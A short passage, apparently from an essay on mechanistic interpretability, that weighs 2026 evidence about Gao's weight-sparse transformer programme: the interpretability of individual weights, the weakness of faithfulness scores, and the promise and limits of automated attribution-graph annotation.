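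Work from 2026 supports Gao's case a little but also weakens it a little. Gao had admitted that randomly chosen weights in his sparse models were much harder to interpret than those in the selected circuits, but *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* later found that many weights can be explained. However, there is also evidence that very different subgraphs can pass the same faithfulness test, which makes a good score weaker evidence of what the model does.

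Automation could matter more than either. Gao's defender was counting on years of effort and perhaps a lot of AI labour, and automated annotation makes that more realistic. It also suits the pragmatists, who are happy to use attribution graphs wherever they are easy to generate. But the agents have so far been weakest at validation, which the ambitious programme needs most. A thousand labelled graphs would give researchers many more hypotheses, but someone would still have to test them.
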